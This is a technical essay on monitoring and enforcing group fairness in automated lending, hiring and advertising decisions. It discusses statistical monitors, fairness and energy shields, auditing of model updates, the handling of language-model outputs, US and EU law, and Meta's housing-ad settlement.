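$$\varepsilon \approx (b-a)\,\sqrt{\frac{9\,n^2\,\tau\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

Here *b* − *a* is the difference between the quantity's largest and smallest possible values. Without the factor 9*n*²τ, the margin would be Hoeffding's, so the monitor needs 9*n*²τ times as many observations to reach the same precision.

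Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated lender with 171 hidden states, which covered details such as whether a borrower would repay. A general formula gave an upper limit of about 170,590 steps for the mixing time. They first monitored the difference between groups A and B in how often an application followed by an approval appeared in the record. Narrowing the margin from 1 to 0.1 would take about four billion observations. If the observations were independent, about 740 would be enough by Hoeffding's inequality.

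Demographic parity would take about a trillion observations, because the monitor has to estimate several probabilities separately and then divide them, which magnifies the errors. The researchers ran the simulation for about 700 million steps. By then the demographic parity estimate had nearly settled, but its guaranteed interval still stretched from −1 to 1.

The method needs too many observations to be usable for lending. Even if each application produced four observations, four billion observations would take a billion applications, or 274 years at 10,000 a day. Much of this requirement comes from the cautious limit on τ. In a smaller experiment with eight states, the general formula gave a limit of 205 steps, while a known sharper result gave 7.45, which cuts the required number of observations by a factor of about 27. But that system was a textbook example whose mixing time mathematicians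 had already worked out.

### Populations that shift with past decisions

Lending can change borrowers' credit scores. A policy that satisfies equal opportunity may give more loans to people in a disadvantaged group who then default, which lowers the group's average score. The 2023 monitor by Henzinger and colleagues tracks this kind of harm by estimating the current gap between two groups' average credit scores. It therefore checks the state of the population, whereas most fairness monitors check decisions.

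The monitor needs a change function, which specifies how much each event shifts a group's average. In the simulated example, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by one point, defaulting lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. In a group of 1,000 people, one repayment therefore raises the average by 0.001 points.

The researchers explain the method with a coin whose bias starts at an unknown value and shifts by a known amount after each toss. Let *D*ᵢ be the total shift that has built up before toss *i*. The estimate of the bias at toss *t* is:

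$$D_t + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - D_i)$$

The bracket subtracts from each outcome the shift that had built up before it. Averaging the results estimates the original bias, and the first term adds back the total shift so far. Suppose heads raises the bias by 0.01, tails lowers it by 0.01, and the first three tosses are heads, heads and tails. The adjusted outcomes are 1, 0.99 and −0.02. Their average is 0.657, and adding back the shift of 0.02 gives 0.677. Three tosses are too few for a good estimate, but the estimate uses every toss, including those made when the bias was different.

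In simulations, the monitor tracked the true gap in credit scores closely and took about three microseconds per update. The gap was smaller when the bank only maximised its returns than when it also enforced equal opportunity, as earlier simulation studies had found. The monitor's estimate does not depend on any assumption about the bank's lending policy, so it stays valid however the bank retrains its model.

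The change function is a much stronger requirement than the researchers suggest when they call their assumptions mild. A real credit score also depends on other lenders, missed phone bills and changes to the scoring formula. Repayment takes months, but the model places it in the same step as the decision. Small errors in the function also accumulate. Suppose each repayment in a group of 1,000 raises a score by 0.8 points instead of the assumed 1. After 5,000 repayments at a steady pace, the group's average has risen by 4 points, not the assumed 5. The averaging removes half of this error, so the estimate is still about half a point too high. The error keeps growing as repayments arrive, while the reported margin narrows. The monitor suits cases where someone controls the rule that changes the population, such as a company's internal points system.

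### Full history, windows and cumulative sums

A developer who knows neither a mixing time nor a change function can still reduce the influence of old decisions by using a sliding window, which covers only the most recent ones. In the retraining example, a window of 1,000 women and 1,000 men contains only the new model's decisions once 1,000 of each have applied after the retraining, and the measured ratio is then about 0.6. The window's size limits how narrow the margin can get. The window must also be short enough to separate the models' decisions. For the alternating lender, a two-month window always covers about equal parts of both models, so it shows almost no gap.

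Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool for models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, applies this idea on a schedule. According to the AWS documentation, the customer names the sensitive groups and bias measures, runs a job to set a baseline, and chooses how often to check. For each window, the tool computes a confidence interval by bootstrapping, or recalculating the measure on many random resamples of the data, according to *Bias drift for models in production*. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the range the customer allows. *Bias Drift Violations* adds that the monitoring job lists any violations in a file.

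AWS interprets an overlap between the confidence interval and the allowed range as a sign that the true value is probably acceptable, which is a mistake for small windows. If a model approves 6 of 20 women and 12 of 20 men, the gap is 0.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.59. If the allowed range goes up to 0.1, the two overlap and AWS raises no alert, even though the best estimate is three times the limit.

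The sample notebook *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Model Bias Monitor for Batch Transform* notes that changes in live data may be temporary or permanent. A temporary problem drops out of the window once it is over, so a developer who wants a record of it has to keep the old results. AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis* states that Model Monitor, the service that runs Clarify's checks, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 and will get no new features.

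Judging each window separately wastes evidence when a small violation persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from one window to the next. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses one to monitor demographic parity, with a limit of 0.1, an extra allowance of 0.01 and an alert once the accumulated excess passes 0.1. In the standard form, the score *S* after each window is:

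$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{gap}_t - 0.11)$$

The table gives approximate average waiting times until an alert, for weekly windows of 200 women and 200 men with approval rates around one half. It covers a persistent gap of 0.13, which violates the limit, and a gap of exactly 0.1, which does not, so any alert there is false.

| Weekly check | Weeks to detect a gap of 0.13 | Weeks until a false alert at 0.1 |
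|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for each window | 11 | 40 |
| Cumulative sum, alert at 0.1 | 5 | 16 |
| Cumulative sum, alert at 0.16 | 8 | 40 |

Much of the cumulative sum's speed at Narla's settings comes from a higher rate of false alerts. When its alert level is raised to match the interval check's false alert rate, it still detects the violation about three weeks sooner. Narla's limits are fixed numbers that don't depend on window size, so a developer would have to choose new ones for each system.

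Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of models and data sets, each with a fairness correction already applied. The test then simulated drift by moving the gap 60% of the way back to its uncorrected size. Nine models set off the alarm within two steps because the correction had never brought their gap below 0.1. Another five did so seven or eight steps into the simulated drift, and seven never did. Because the drift was simulated and its size depended on that of the earlier correction, the test does not show how often live models would drift.

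Tiny groups caused at least one of the early alarms. For a model trained on American census data, the gap between the most and least favoured ethnic groups was 0.373, but it fell to 0.078 when groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data were excluded. Weekly windows make the problem worse, since a group with 30 members in a year may have none in most weeks.

### When the owner keeps updating the model

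A monitor can detect an update only after the updated model has made decisions about people. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor could work out in advance which updates would leave demographic parity unchanged. This matters because an audit can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model before the audit ends.

An earlier method allowed an update only if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of test cases. The set had to be informative enough to nearly determine the whole model, which left little room for a real update. In Ajarra and Basu's setting, the auditor receives a random sample of people and the old model's decisions about them, and the owner names a class of possible replacements, such as neural networks of a certain design. The auditor does not need to know the old model's type.

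A weak audit has to find one replacement whose gap in selection rates is as close to the old model's as the class allows, within a tolerance ε. A strong audit has to find all such replacements. Ajarra and Basu prove that the sample needed for a weak audit grows at least in proportion to SP/ε², and that their algorithm succeeds with a sample of the order of:

$$\frac{32}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\varepsilon^2}\,\max\left\{\ln\frac{2}{\delta},\; 2\,\mathrm{SP}\,\ln\frac{32e}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

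δ is the allowed failure probability, and α is one group's share of the sample. SP, the statistical parity dimension, measures how many different patterns of discrimination the class can produce. Suppose the replacements are all rules that separate approvals from refusals with a straight line on a two-dimensional chart. Such rules can produce all eight possible combinations of decisions on three suitably placed people. If two are women and one is a man, several combinations discriminate in the same way, and merging them leaves five patterns. SP is the base-2 logarithm of five, about 2.3. If SP is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

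The formula as written requires about 2.5 million decisions even for these simple rules, with equal groups and both ε and δ set to 0.05. Measuring the gap of a single fixed model to the same precision takes about 7,000 decisions with Hoeffding's inequality. The result is more useful for showing how the difficulty grows than for planning an audit. For example, the requirement rises about fivefold if one group makes up 5% of the sample instead of half.

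The updates that preserve parity are simply those whose gap is close enough to the reference value. With μ(*f*) as the gap of model *f*, and *f*\* as the replacement that best matches the old model, they form the set:

$$\{f : |\mu(f) - \mu(f^*)| \leq \varepsilon\}$$

A model in this set can still be unfair. If the old model had a gap of 0.2, a replacement with a gap near 0.2 qualifies. Ajarra and Basu define the gap as an absolute value, so a model that favours men by 0.2 can replace one that favours women by 0.2, and the alternating lender would pass every month. An auditor who cares which group is favoured should keep the sign of the gap. The guarantee covers only changes to the model, because a replacement that preserves parity for one population of applicants may not do so for another.

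Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple statistical model with random forests and neural networks in experiments on COMPAS and student-performance data. They report that with 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the student data. But they also state in the text that errors for parity-preserving models are consistently below 0.005, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

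### Language models as decision procedures

Ajarra and Basu suggest that their method would suit language models, which developers update often, but they leave testing this to future work. Monitoring a language model at runtime raises several other problems.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same application may be approved on one run and rejected on the next. This breaks the pure-function assumption but has little effect on a group check, because each group still has a probability of approval, which now reflects chance in the model as well as in who applies. A bigger concern is that results may not be independent. If a recruiter pastes ten CVs into one prompt and asks for the best three, each applicant's result depends on the other nine, so the safest course is to treat the whole batch as one observation.

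Randomness also makes it important to define what counts as a decision. Suppose a model approves women with probability 0.3 and men with probability 0.5, and everyone who is rejected tries again with a fresh draw, up to three attempts in total. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.6 per attempt. Per person, the approval rates are about 66% and 88%, and the ratio is 0.75. If men are more likely than women to try again, the ratio per person will be lower.

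The model's answer is text, and the fairness definition needs a yes or a no. Code that converts one to the other has to deal with replies such as "promising, but I would need more information". Suppose a model gives these results:

| Applicants | Clear approval | Clear refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women | 400 | 350 | 250 |
| 1,000 men | 540 | 410 | 50 |

If the monitor leaves out the unclear replies, the approval rates are 53% and 57%, and the ratio is 0.94. If the company treats an unclear reply as a refusal, the real rates are 40% and 54%, and the ratio is 0.74. The monitor should therefore record what the company did with each application and count unclear replies separately for each group. Asking the model to answer in a fixed format reduces the number of unclear replies, but it also changes the prompt, which could alter the decisions.

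Silent version changes are harder to handle because a company that rents a model over the internet may not learn that the supplier has replaced it. Where the supplier offers fixed versions, the company can choose one and log it with each decision, along with the prompt and the randomness settings. The monitor can then start a new count whenever any of these changes. The monitor still needs a window or a cumulative sum to handle unannounced changes.

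Each time the check starts again, the new version begins with no evidence against it. In the earlier worked example, with selection rates of 30% and 50%, continuous checking with confidence intervals took about 7,000 decisions to establish a violation. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a month and changes its prompt every quarter would make only 3,000 decisions with each version, too few to establish that violation. It could change the prompt less often or use the more efficient betting test.

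### One component and the whole pipeline

A language model often makes only part of a decision. In hiring, one model may screen CVs, another may score interviews, and a manager may choose from those who remain. If an applicant has to pass every stage, the ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage, where each stage counts only the people who reached it:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{hired} \mid w)}{\Pr(\text{hired} \mid m)} = \prod_{k} \frac{\Pr(\text{passes stage } k \mid w,\ \text{reached } k)}{\Pr(\text{passes stage } k \mid m,\ \text{reached } k)}$$

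If three stages each have a ratio of 0.85, each stage passes the 0.8 rule, but the pipeline fails because its combined ratio is 0.61. A pipeline can also pass when one of its stages fails. For example, a screening stage with a ratio of 0.7 followed by an interview stage with a ratio of 1.2 gives a combined ratio of 0.84.

Components with no gap between groups can still form an unfair pipeline. Suppose a lender approves anyone whom either of two models accepts, and each model accepts half of the women and half of the men. If both models accept the same women, the lender approves 50% of women. If their decisions on men are independent, it approves 75% of men, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.67. A monitor on each model would report parity, because neither monitor has data on how the models' decisions overlap. Narla likewise notes that it is unclear how a fairness correction applied to each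 model separately would work on a combination of models.

The developer should attach the fairness definition to the function that returns the final decision, and use monitors on the individual stages to find the source of a violation. Some components have no selection rate of their own. For example, a language model that only summarises case files for a human official doesn't approve or refuse anyone. If its summaries leave out one group's strengths, the effect on selection rates appears only in the official's decisions, so the monitor needs a record of those decisions, even if the official makes them outside the software.

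## Stopping or changing decisions when a definition is violated

When a check finds a violation, the software can alert the developer, halt the decision procedure, or overwrite some of its decisions, and each option burdens different people.

An alert does not change the program's decisions by itself. Suppose the program in the earlier example, which selects 30% of group A and 50% of group B, makes 1,000 decisions a month, 400 of them about group A. To meet the 0.8 rule, it would have to select at least 40% of group A. If the company keeps using the program while the developer looks for the cause, the program rejects about 40 more members of group A each month than one that just met the rule.

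Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's 2019 library halts the program instead, which stops every decision as well as the unfair refusals. If the repair takes two weeks, about 500 people have to wait, and 300 of them belong to the group that the program favoured. The company may ask its staff to decide in the meantime, though their selection rates could be worse. A false alarm causes the same delay with no benefit. A two-week delay is often acceptable for loan applications but not for bail hearings.

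Restarting the program is also awkward. If the developer keeps the old totals, the check will probably fail again at the next decision, but if the developer clears them, the program may need thousands of decisions to establish the same violation again. Neither an alert nor a halt helps the people the program has already turned down unless the company reconsiders them.

A shield is code that observes live decisions and may overwrite one to keep a fairness measure within a target range. Decisions are not delayed, but some applicants get a different decision from the one the procedure recommended.

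### Fairness shields

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the first method for enforcing group fairness on a system already in use. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the procedure's recommendation and the penalty assigned to changing it, then issues the final decision. It needs no other information about the applicant.

The developer or the decision procedure supplies a number as the penalty for changing a decision. If every change has a penalty of 1, the shield makes as few changes as it can. If the penalty rises with the procedure's confidence, the shield tends to change borderline decisions. To plan ahead, the shield also needs the probability of each combination of group, recommendation and penalty among future applicants.

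The developer sets a horizon of *T* decisions and a limit κ on the gap between the groups. The shield has to bring the observed gap within κ by decision *T*, whatever order people arrive in, at the lowest expected cost. It works this out backwards. Let *v*(τ) be the lowest expected cost from now on, given the history τ. At the horizon:

$$v(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gap is at most } \kappa \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

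Before the horizon, the shield compares following the recommendation with changing it, and averages over the applicants *x* who might come next, each with probability θ(*x*) and a cost of change *c*:

$$v(\tau) = \sum_{x} \theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(\tau, \text{follow}),\; v(\tau, \text{change}) + c\,\}$$

Suppose a lender has a horizon of 20 decisions, a limit of 0.15 and a cost of 1 per change. After 18 decisions, it has approved 4 of 9 women and 5 of 9 men. Refusing a woman or approving a man would widen the gap, and the final gap will exceed 0.15 only if both remaining decisions widen it. Assume that half of all recommendations would widen the gap.

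If the 19th decision widens the gap, the 20th must not, and there is a 50% chance that the shield will have to change the 20th. Leaving the 19th decision unchanged therefore has an expected cost of 0.5. Changing it would cost 1, so the shield does not intervene. If the 19th applicant were a borderline case and changing the decision cost only 0.3, the shield would change it.

For demographic parity, histories with the same four counts (women, approved women, men, approved men) can be treated as one case. The number of cases therefore grows with the fourth power of *T*, rather than exponentially as it would if every history were listed separately. The computation took about a second for 100 decisions.

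Cano and colleagues offer four types of shield. FinHzn, the type just described, covers a single horizon. The other three are designed to keep the decisions made so far fair overall at the end of every period, such as each quarter.

Static-Fair reuses the same FinHzn shield in each period, which can leave the overall result unfair even if every period is fair. If a lender refuses all its applicants in one period, 1 woman and 49 men, then approves all its applicants in the next, 49 women and 1 man, the gap in approval rates is zero in both periods but 0.96 overall. Static-BW avoids this by keeping each group's selection rate inside one fixed band, such as 50% to 60%. For a band that wide, it needs at least ten people from each group in every period, and it stops intervening if there are fewer. Dynamic shields compute a new plan at the start of each period from the totals so far.

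The researchers tested the shields on four standard data sets: Adult (income), COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. The classifiers were neural networks, one trained in the ordinary way and four with methods meant to make them fairer. Without a shield, 44% of runs broke the limit for demographic parity and 65% broke it for equal opportunity. The table gives the results with shields. Its fairness figures cover limits from 0.05 to 0.2, and its accuracy losses are averages for each data set and classifier at a limit of 0.1. The researchers tested the periodic shields only on the ordinary classifier.

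| Shield | Runs fair, demographic parity | Runs fair, equal opportunity | Accuracy lost, demographic parity | Accuracy lost, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinHzn | 100% | 100% | 0–9% | 2–60% |
| Static-Fair | 96% | 100% | 2–9% | 3–62% |
| Static-BW | 83% | 56% | 6–12% | 3–11% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 1–2% | 2–14% |

For demographic parity, the Dynamic shield did very well. Cano and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small in most cases, but that is hard to accept for equal opportunity. The losses there are close to what the classifier would lose by giving everyone the same negative answer:

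| Data set | Accuracy without a shield | Accuracy if every answer were "no" | Loss that would cause | Loss with FinHzn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 85.2% | 75.2% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing (age) | 91.3% | 88.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| COMPAS (race) | 64.8% | 54.5% | 15.9% | 18.9% |
| German Credit (sex) | about 74% | 30.0% | about 59% | 54.4% |

A lender that refuses everyone satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, because it approves 0% of the good borrowers in each group. The match suggests that the shield often got its perfect fairness score in roughly this way. In German Credit, where 70% of the applicants are good risks, the shielded classifier was correct less than half the time.

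Requiring fairness in every possible run pushes a shield in this direction. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants are men and the last is a woman. Her group's selection rate will be either 0% or 100%. With a limit of 0.1, the shield must already have approved at least 90 of the men or at most 9. That order is very unlikely, but small groups create a milder version of the same problem. In the Bank Marketing data, the smaller age group makes up 2.6% of the records, so only two or three of its members would appear in 100 decisions. This probably explains why that data set had the largest losses for demographic parity under FinHzn.

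*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the shields paper's first author, concedes that guarding against such orders can be overly conservative. The thesis repeats the experiments with the classifier's confidence as the cost. For equal opportunity on German Credit, the FinHzn shields still lost 36% to 50% of accuracy at a looser limit of 0.15. The thesis also points out that the data's labels may themselves be biased, so a decision counted as wrong by this measure is not always a mistake. That is a reasonable defence of a 5% loss, but it doesn't justify refusing nearly everyone.

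### Energy shields

A fairness shield may leave decisions unchanged for most of a run and then control every decision near the end. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propose a gentler method that changes decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance.

The simplest version of the shield monitors one stream of yes-or-no decisions and tracks μ, the share approved so far. The developer chooses a pivot and an energy function ζ(μ), which is zero at the pivot and rises on either side. If μ is above the pivot, the shield changes each approval to a refusal with probability ζ(μ) and leaves refusals alone. If μ is below the pivot, it changes each refusal to an approval with probability ζ(μ) and leaves approvals alone.

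Suppose a procedure approves people with probability 0.7, the target is 0.5, and the energy is three times the squared deviation from the target:

$$\zeta(\mu) = 3(\mu - 0.5)^2$$

When μ is above 0.5, the next applicant's chance of approval is 0.7 × (1 − ζ(μ)):

| Share approved so far | Energy | Next applicant's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.120 | 0.616 |
| 0.65 | 0.068 | 0.653 |
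| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.679 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.700 |

At 0.70, the next approval is less likely than the average so far, so the average tends to fall. At 0.60 it tends to rise. It settles where the two are equal. Writing *d* for μ − 0.5:

$$0.5 + d = 0.7(1 - 3d^2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{2.68}}{4.2} \approx 0.152$$

The average settles at about 0.652, only a quarter of the way from 0.7 to the target, and the shield changes just under 5% of all decisions. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 4, the highest value at which this formula keeps the energy from exceeding 1, lowers the average only to 0.643.

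The trouble is that the energy vanishes at the pivot. A shield whose pivot is the target stops pushing just as it gets there, while the procedure keeps pulling the average back towards 0.7. Cano and colleagues prove that for a procedure with approval probability *p*, the average settles at a lower value μ\* exactly when:

$$\zeta(\mu^*) = \frac{p - \mu^*}{p}$$

For μ to settle at 0.5, the energy at 0.5 must be 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.286, so the pivot must be below 0.5. The function 1 − exp(−33.6(μ − 0.4)²), which has its pivot at 0.4, works. The long-run share of changed decisions always equals the distance between *p* and μ\*, so this shield changes 20% of decisions.

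The paper also limits the chance of being outside a tolerated range [*L*, *U*] after *t* decisions, once a short starting phase is over:

$$\Pr(\text{outside}) \leq e^{-t(L-\mu^*)^2/32} + e^{-t(U-\mu^*)^2/32}$$

If the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the average settles at 0.5, this bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about 2,200 decisions. It reaches 5% after about 11,800. The true probability falls much faster, so the researchers compute it exactly for the early decisions and use the formula only for the rest. A search then finds the weakest energy function that meets the developer's requirements.

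The same method works on the difference between two groups' selection rates. The invented lender from the first section approves 70% of men and 50% of women. For the difference to settle at 0.05, the energy at that point has to be (0.2 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.2), or 0.125. In the long run, the shield would refuse one in eight of the men the lender would have approved and approve one in eight of the women the lender would have refused, which brings the approval rates to 61.25% for men and 56.25% for women.

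If the shield were applied to the original 1,000 applicants, about 53 men would lose their loans and 25 women would gain one. The shield picks them at random, regardless of how close each case was. About 48 of those men would have repaid, and about 20 of those women would default. The lender's true positive rate, originally 80% for both sexes, would fall to 70% for men and rise to 82.5% for women, so the correction for demographic parity would violate equal opportunity.

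Cano and colleagues tested classifiers trained in three ways on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, running them on 500 people at a time. They allowed a fairness gap of up to 0.15 during the run and aimed for at most 0.075 over the long term.

| Shield | Average gap after 500 people | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

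The energy shield left the smallest average gap, but the older shields only had to keep the gap within 0.15. The Dynamic shield met that limit with a quarter as many changes as the energy shield. In a separate test on a single stream, the older shields also had to meet the stricter target, and they intervened much more than the energy shield. The energy shield's guarantee applies only in the long run, and after 500 people its gap for the ordinary classifier on German Credit was still 0.095.

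### Refused because of who came before

Return to the lender with two decisions left. Suppose the 19th applicant is a woman whom the lender refuses, and the 20th is a man whom it wants to approve. The shield refuses him. If the lender had approved the woman, he would have got his loan, although nothing about him or his finances would be different. Many people would say that the shield has wronged him, and the argument runs as follows:

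1. A decision about a person should depend on facts about that person that are relevant to the decision.
2. A shield sometimes changes a decision because of the sex of the applicant and the results of earlier applicants.
3. Neither is a relevant fact about whether this person will repay.
4. The shield therefore treats some people as they should not be treated.

The second step is simply how shields work, since their input is the history and the applicant's group. The dispute is about the others.

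One reply is that many decisions already depend on who else applied. A good candidate for a single job loses if a better one applies, but that candidate loses on merit, and the man in the example does not. The reply works better where the balance of a group matters in itself. In an example from Cano and colleagues, a customer service team in a bilingual country needs speakers of both languages. If it already has plenty of speakers of one language, another is less useful to it, whereas a lender has no comparable need for borrowers of either sex.

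Another reply is that the man had no right to the original recommendation, because it came from a biased procedure. This is somewhat persuasive if the bias inflated men's scores generally, but a shield can't identify which men benefited. In the lender example, nine out of ten of the men who lost their loans would have repaid.

Developers can also soften the effect. A fairness shield that penalizes changes more when the classifier was more confident tends to change borderline cases, where the original decision was close to arbitrary. An energy shield spreads the risk of a changed decision, so that it doesn't all fall on the last few applicants before a deadline. But both shields still treat two people with identical records differently because of their sex.

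The most convincing answer is to change only refusals into approvals, so that nobody loses a loan because of earlier applicants. The invented lender would have to approve 60 more women to reduce the gap to 0.05 this way. If it chose them at random from the women it had refused, 48 would default, which would harm them as well as the lender. It could reduce the defaults by choosing the women who seemed most likely to repay. But this remedy can't be used when the number of places is fixed, as in most hiring. Men who were refused despite having records as good as those of the newly approved women could also complain.

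Cano Córdoba suggests another arrangement, in which the shield adjusts the recommendations before a human expert makes the decision. This helps the applicant only if the expert knows which recommendations the shield changed.

The objection seems strong for loans, jobs and bail, where one decision can greatly affect someone who did nothing to cause the imbalance. It is much weaker for advertising, where nobody is entitled to see a particular advertisement at a particular moment.

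### Changing decisions by group under US and EU law

American law restricts the most direct uses of a shield. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A shield that overwrites hiring test results based on applicants' sex appears to break this rule.

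In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against applicants on grounds including race and sex. If a shield changed a man's loan approval to a denial because of his sex, he would have an obvious complaint. Narla notes that the Act does not adopt the four-fifths rule, so the lender could not defend the denial by saying it had to reach a ratio of 0.8.

Wanting to avoid unequal results is not a sufficient defence either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. An employer that discards results for this reason needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court ruled that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone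 else.

Federal pressure to correct unequal results has weakened. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the EEOC plans to withdraw its guidelines. In 2026, an American employer therefore faces less risk from federal agencies if it leaves a gap alone, but as much risk as before if it closes the gap by changing individual results. A monitor is safer because it doesn't change anyone's decision. The developer can respond to its alarm by dropping a requirement that screens out one group without good reason, then applying the new rule to everyone.

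EU law allows somewhat more of what it calls positive action, at least in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that required an individual assessment and allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. A shield that automatically overwrites decisions without comparing qualifications looks more like the *Kalanke* rule. It would be closer to the *Marschall* rule if it instead sent the case to a person who could weigh both candidates' circumstances.

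Article 4a of the AI Act can permit a developer to process someone's ethnicity, but not to decide differently because of it. The developer would still have to satisfy equality law. No ruling on a runtime fairness shield is known in either jurisdiction.

### When correcting outputs does harm

The best recent evidence on changing a model's outputs comes from Narla's test of ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the Fairlearn library that is applied before deployment. It leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off for a favourable result. The drift simulation described earlier used this correction.

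Correction for demographic parity usually narrowed large gaps, doing so in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and the fifth disappeared when the tool chose its cut-offs on records that the model had not trained on.

When the model was already nearly fair, correction widened the gap in three of four cases. In one, on loans to agricultural businesses, the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. This supports checking for a violation before intervening, but it is weak evidence that correction does serious harm. There were only four such cases, the gaps stayed well below 0.1, and two of the three gaps that widened were between types of business, not groups of people.

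The result was more troubling for consumer loans, where the model predicted which borrowers would default. Before correction, it flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. Correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the true default rate of 20%. If a lender had refused everyone the model flagged, access to credit would have been more equal across income groups but far worse for all of them, including the poorest.

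Part of that rise may be unrelated to fairness, because the tool also replaced the model's default cut-off with one that balances the two kinds of error, and Narla did not test that change separately. Even so, the result shows why a monitor should report each group's selection rate alongside the ratio. The equal-opportunity results for fairness shields suggest the same danger at runtime.

### Meta's housing advertisements

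Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used automatic enforcement in production. The US Justice Department sued Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements on 21 June 2022, and the two settled six days later, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). One allegation concerned delivery, the step in which Meta's software picks who sees an advertisement from the eligible audience chosen by the advertiser. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department Finalizes Compliance Metrics for Meta's (Formerly Facebook) Target Advertising System* (2023) explains that the settlement required a new system to reduce differences in sex, race and ethnicity between the eligible audience and the people who saw the advertisement.

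Meta's Variance Reduction System works much like a shield for ad audiences. It compares the people an ad has reached so far with the eligible audience and adjusts later delivery to bring the two closer together. EMARKETER's *Meta introduces system to equitably distribute housing, credit, and employment ads* reports that Meta estimates race and ethnicity with the surname-and-location method described earlier. Errors in those estimates carry over into the correction.

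Meta had to meet its targets in stages. According to the US Attorney's statement in Talk of the Sound's *US Attorney Reaches Settlement With Meta Platforms (Facebook) over Algorithmic Housing Discrimination* (2023), by 31 December 2023 Meta had to reduce variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and variance by estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less for 81.0%.

These targets are looser than they sound. If the variance is a difference in percentage points, an advertisement whose eligible audience is 50% women could pass with an actual audience that is 40% women. Women would then have seen it at two thirds of the men's rate, which would fail the 0.8 rule. An ethnic group could fall from 12% of the eligible audience to 2% of the actual one. The measure also compares only shares, so Meta could meet it by showing an advertisement to fewer people from the over-represented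 group, without reaching anyone new.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported in July, before the December deadline, that an independent reviewer had verified that the system met the agreed standards. This shows that Meta complied with the settlement's measure, but not that ad delivery had become fair. Meta also planned to extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit.

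The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and there is no known public statement on whether the court extended its oversight or whether Meta still runs the system.

The case suggests that enforcement is feasible, since Meta applied a correction across a huge number of automated decisions and an outsider could check the result. It is less informative about loans or jobs, because a person who misses a housing advertisement may see it an hour later but may have no second chance at a loan denied because of a correction.

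### What shields assume about a learned classifier

Both kinds of shield treat the classifier as a black box, so they work as easily with a neural network as with handwritten rules. They still require information about the classifier and the people it classifies.

The shield needs each applicant's group before it issues the decision, and an inferred group can lead it to correct the wrong person's result. For equal opportunity, fairness shields also need the true outcome after each decision, even for applicants they refuse, so they are unsuitable for most lending. The published experiments cover only yes-or-no decisions and two groups at a time. In these experiments, past decisions do not affect who applies next, although a shield that refuses many men may well discourage other men from applying.

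The hardest requirement to meet is knowing how often the classifier will approve members of each group. If this estimate is wrong, a FinHzn shield still meets the limit, but it may change more decisions than necessary. In their experiments, Cano and colleagues assumed that approvals and refusals were equally likely, but in the Bank Marketing data, for example, only 11% of the labels are positive. Better estimates might have reduced some of the losses.

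The 2025 survey by Cano and colleagues proposes a rule that depends more heavily on these probabilities. It leaves a decision alone if the procedure has a high enough chance, say 95%, of ending in the target range without intervention, and otherwise reverses it. As printed, the rule does this even when the reversal doesn't help. If a procedure approves half of all applicants and the target is 70% to 80%, reversing every decision still leaves about half approved, so the average never reaches the target. A developer should also require that a reversal move the average towards the target.

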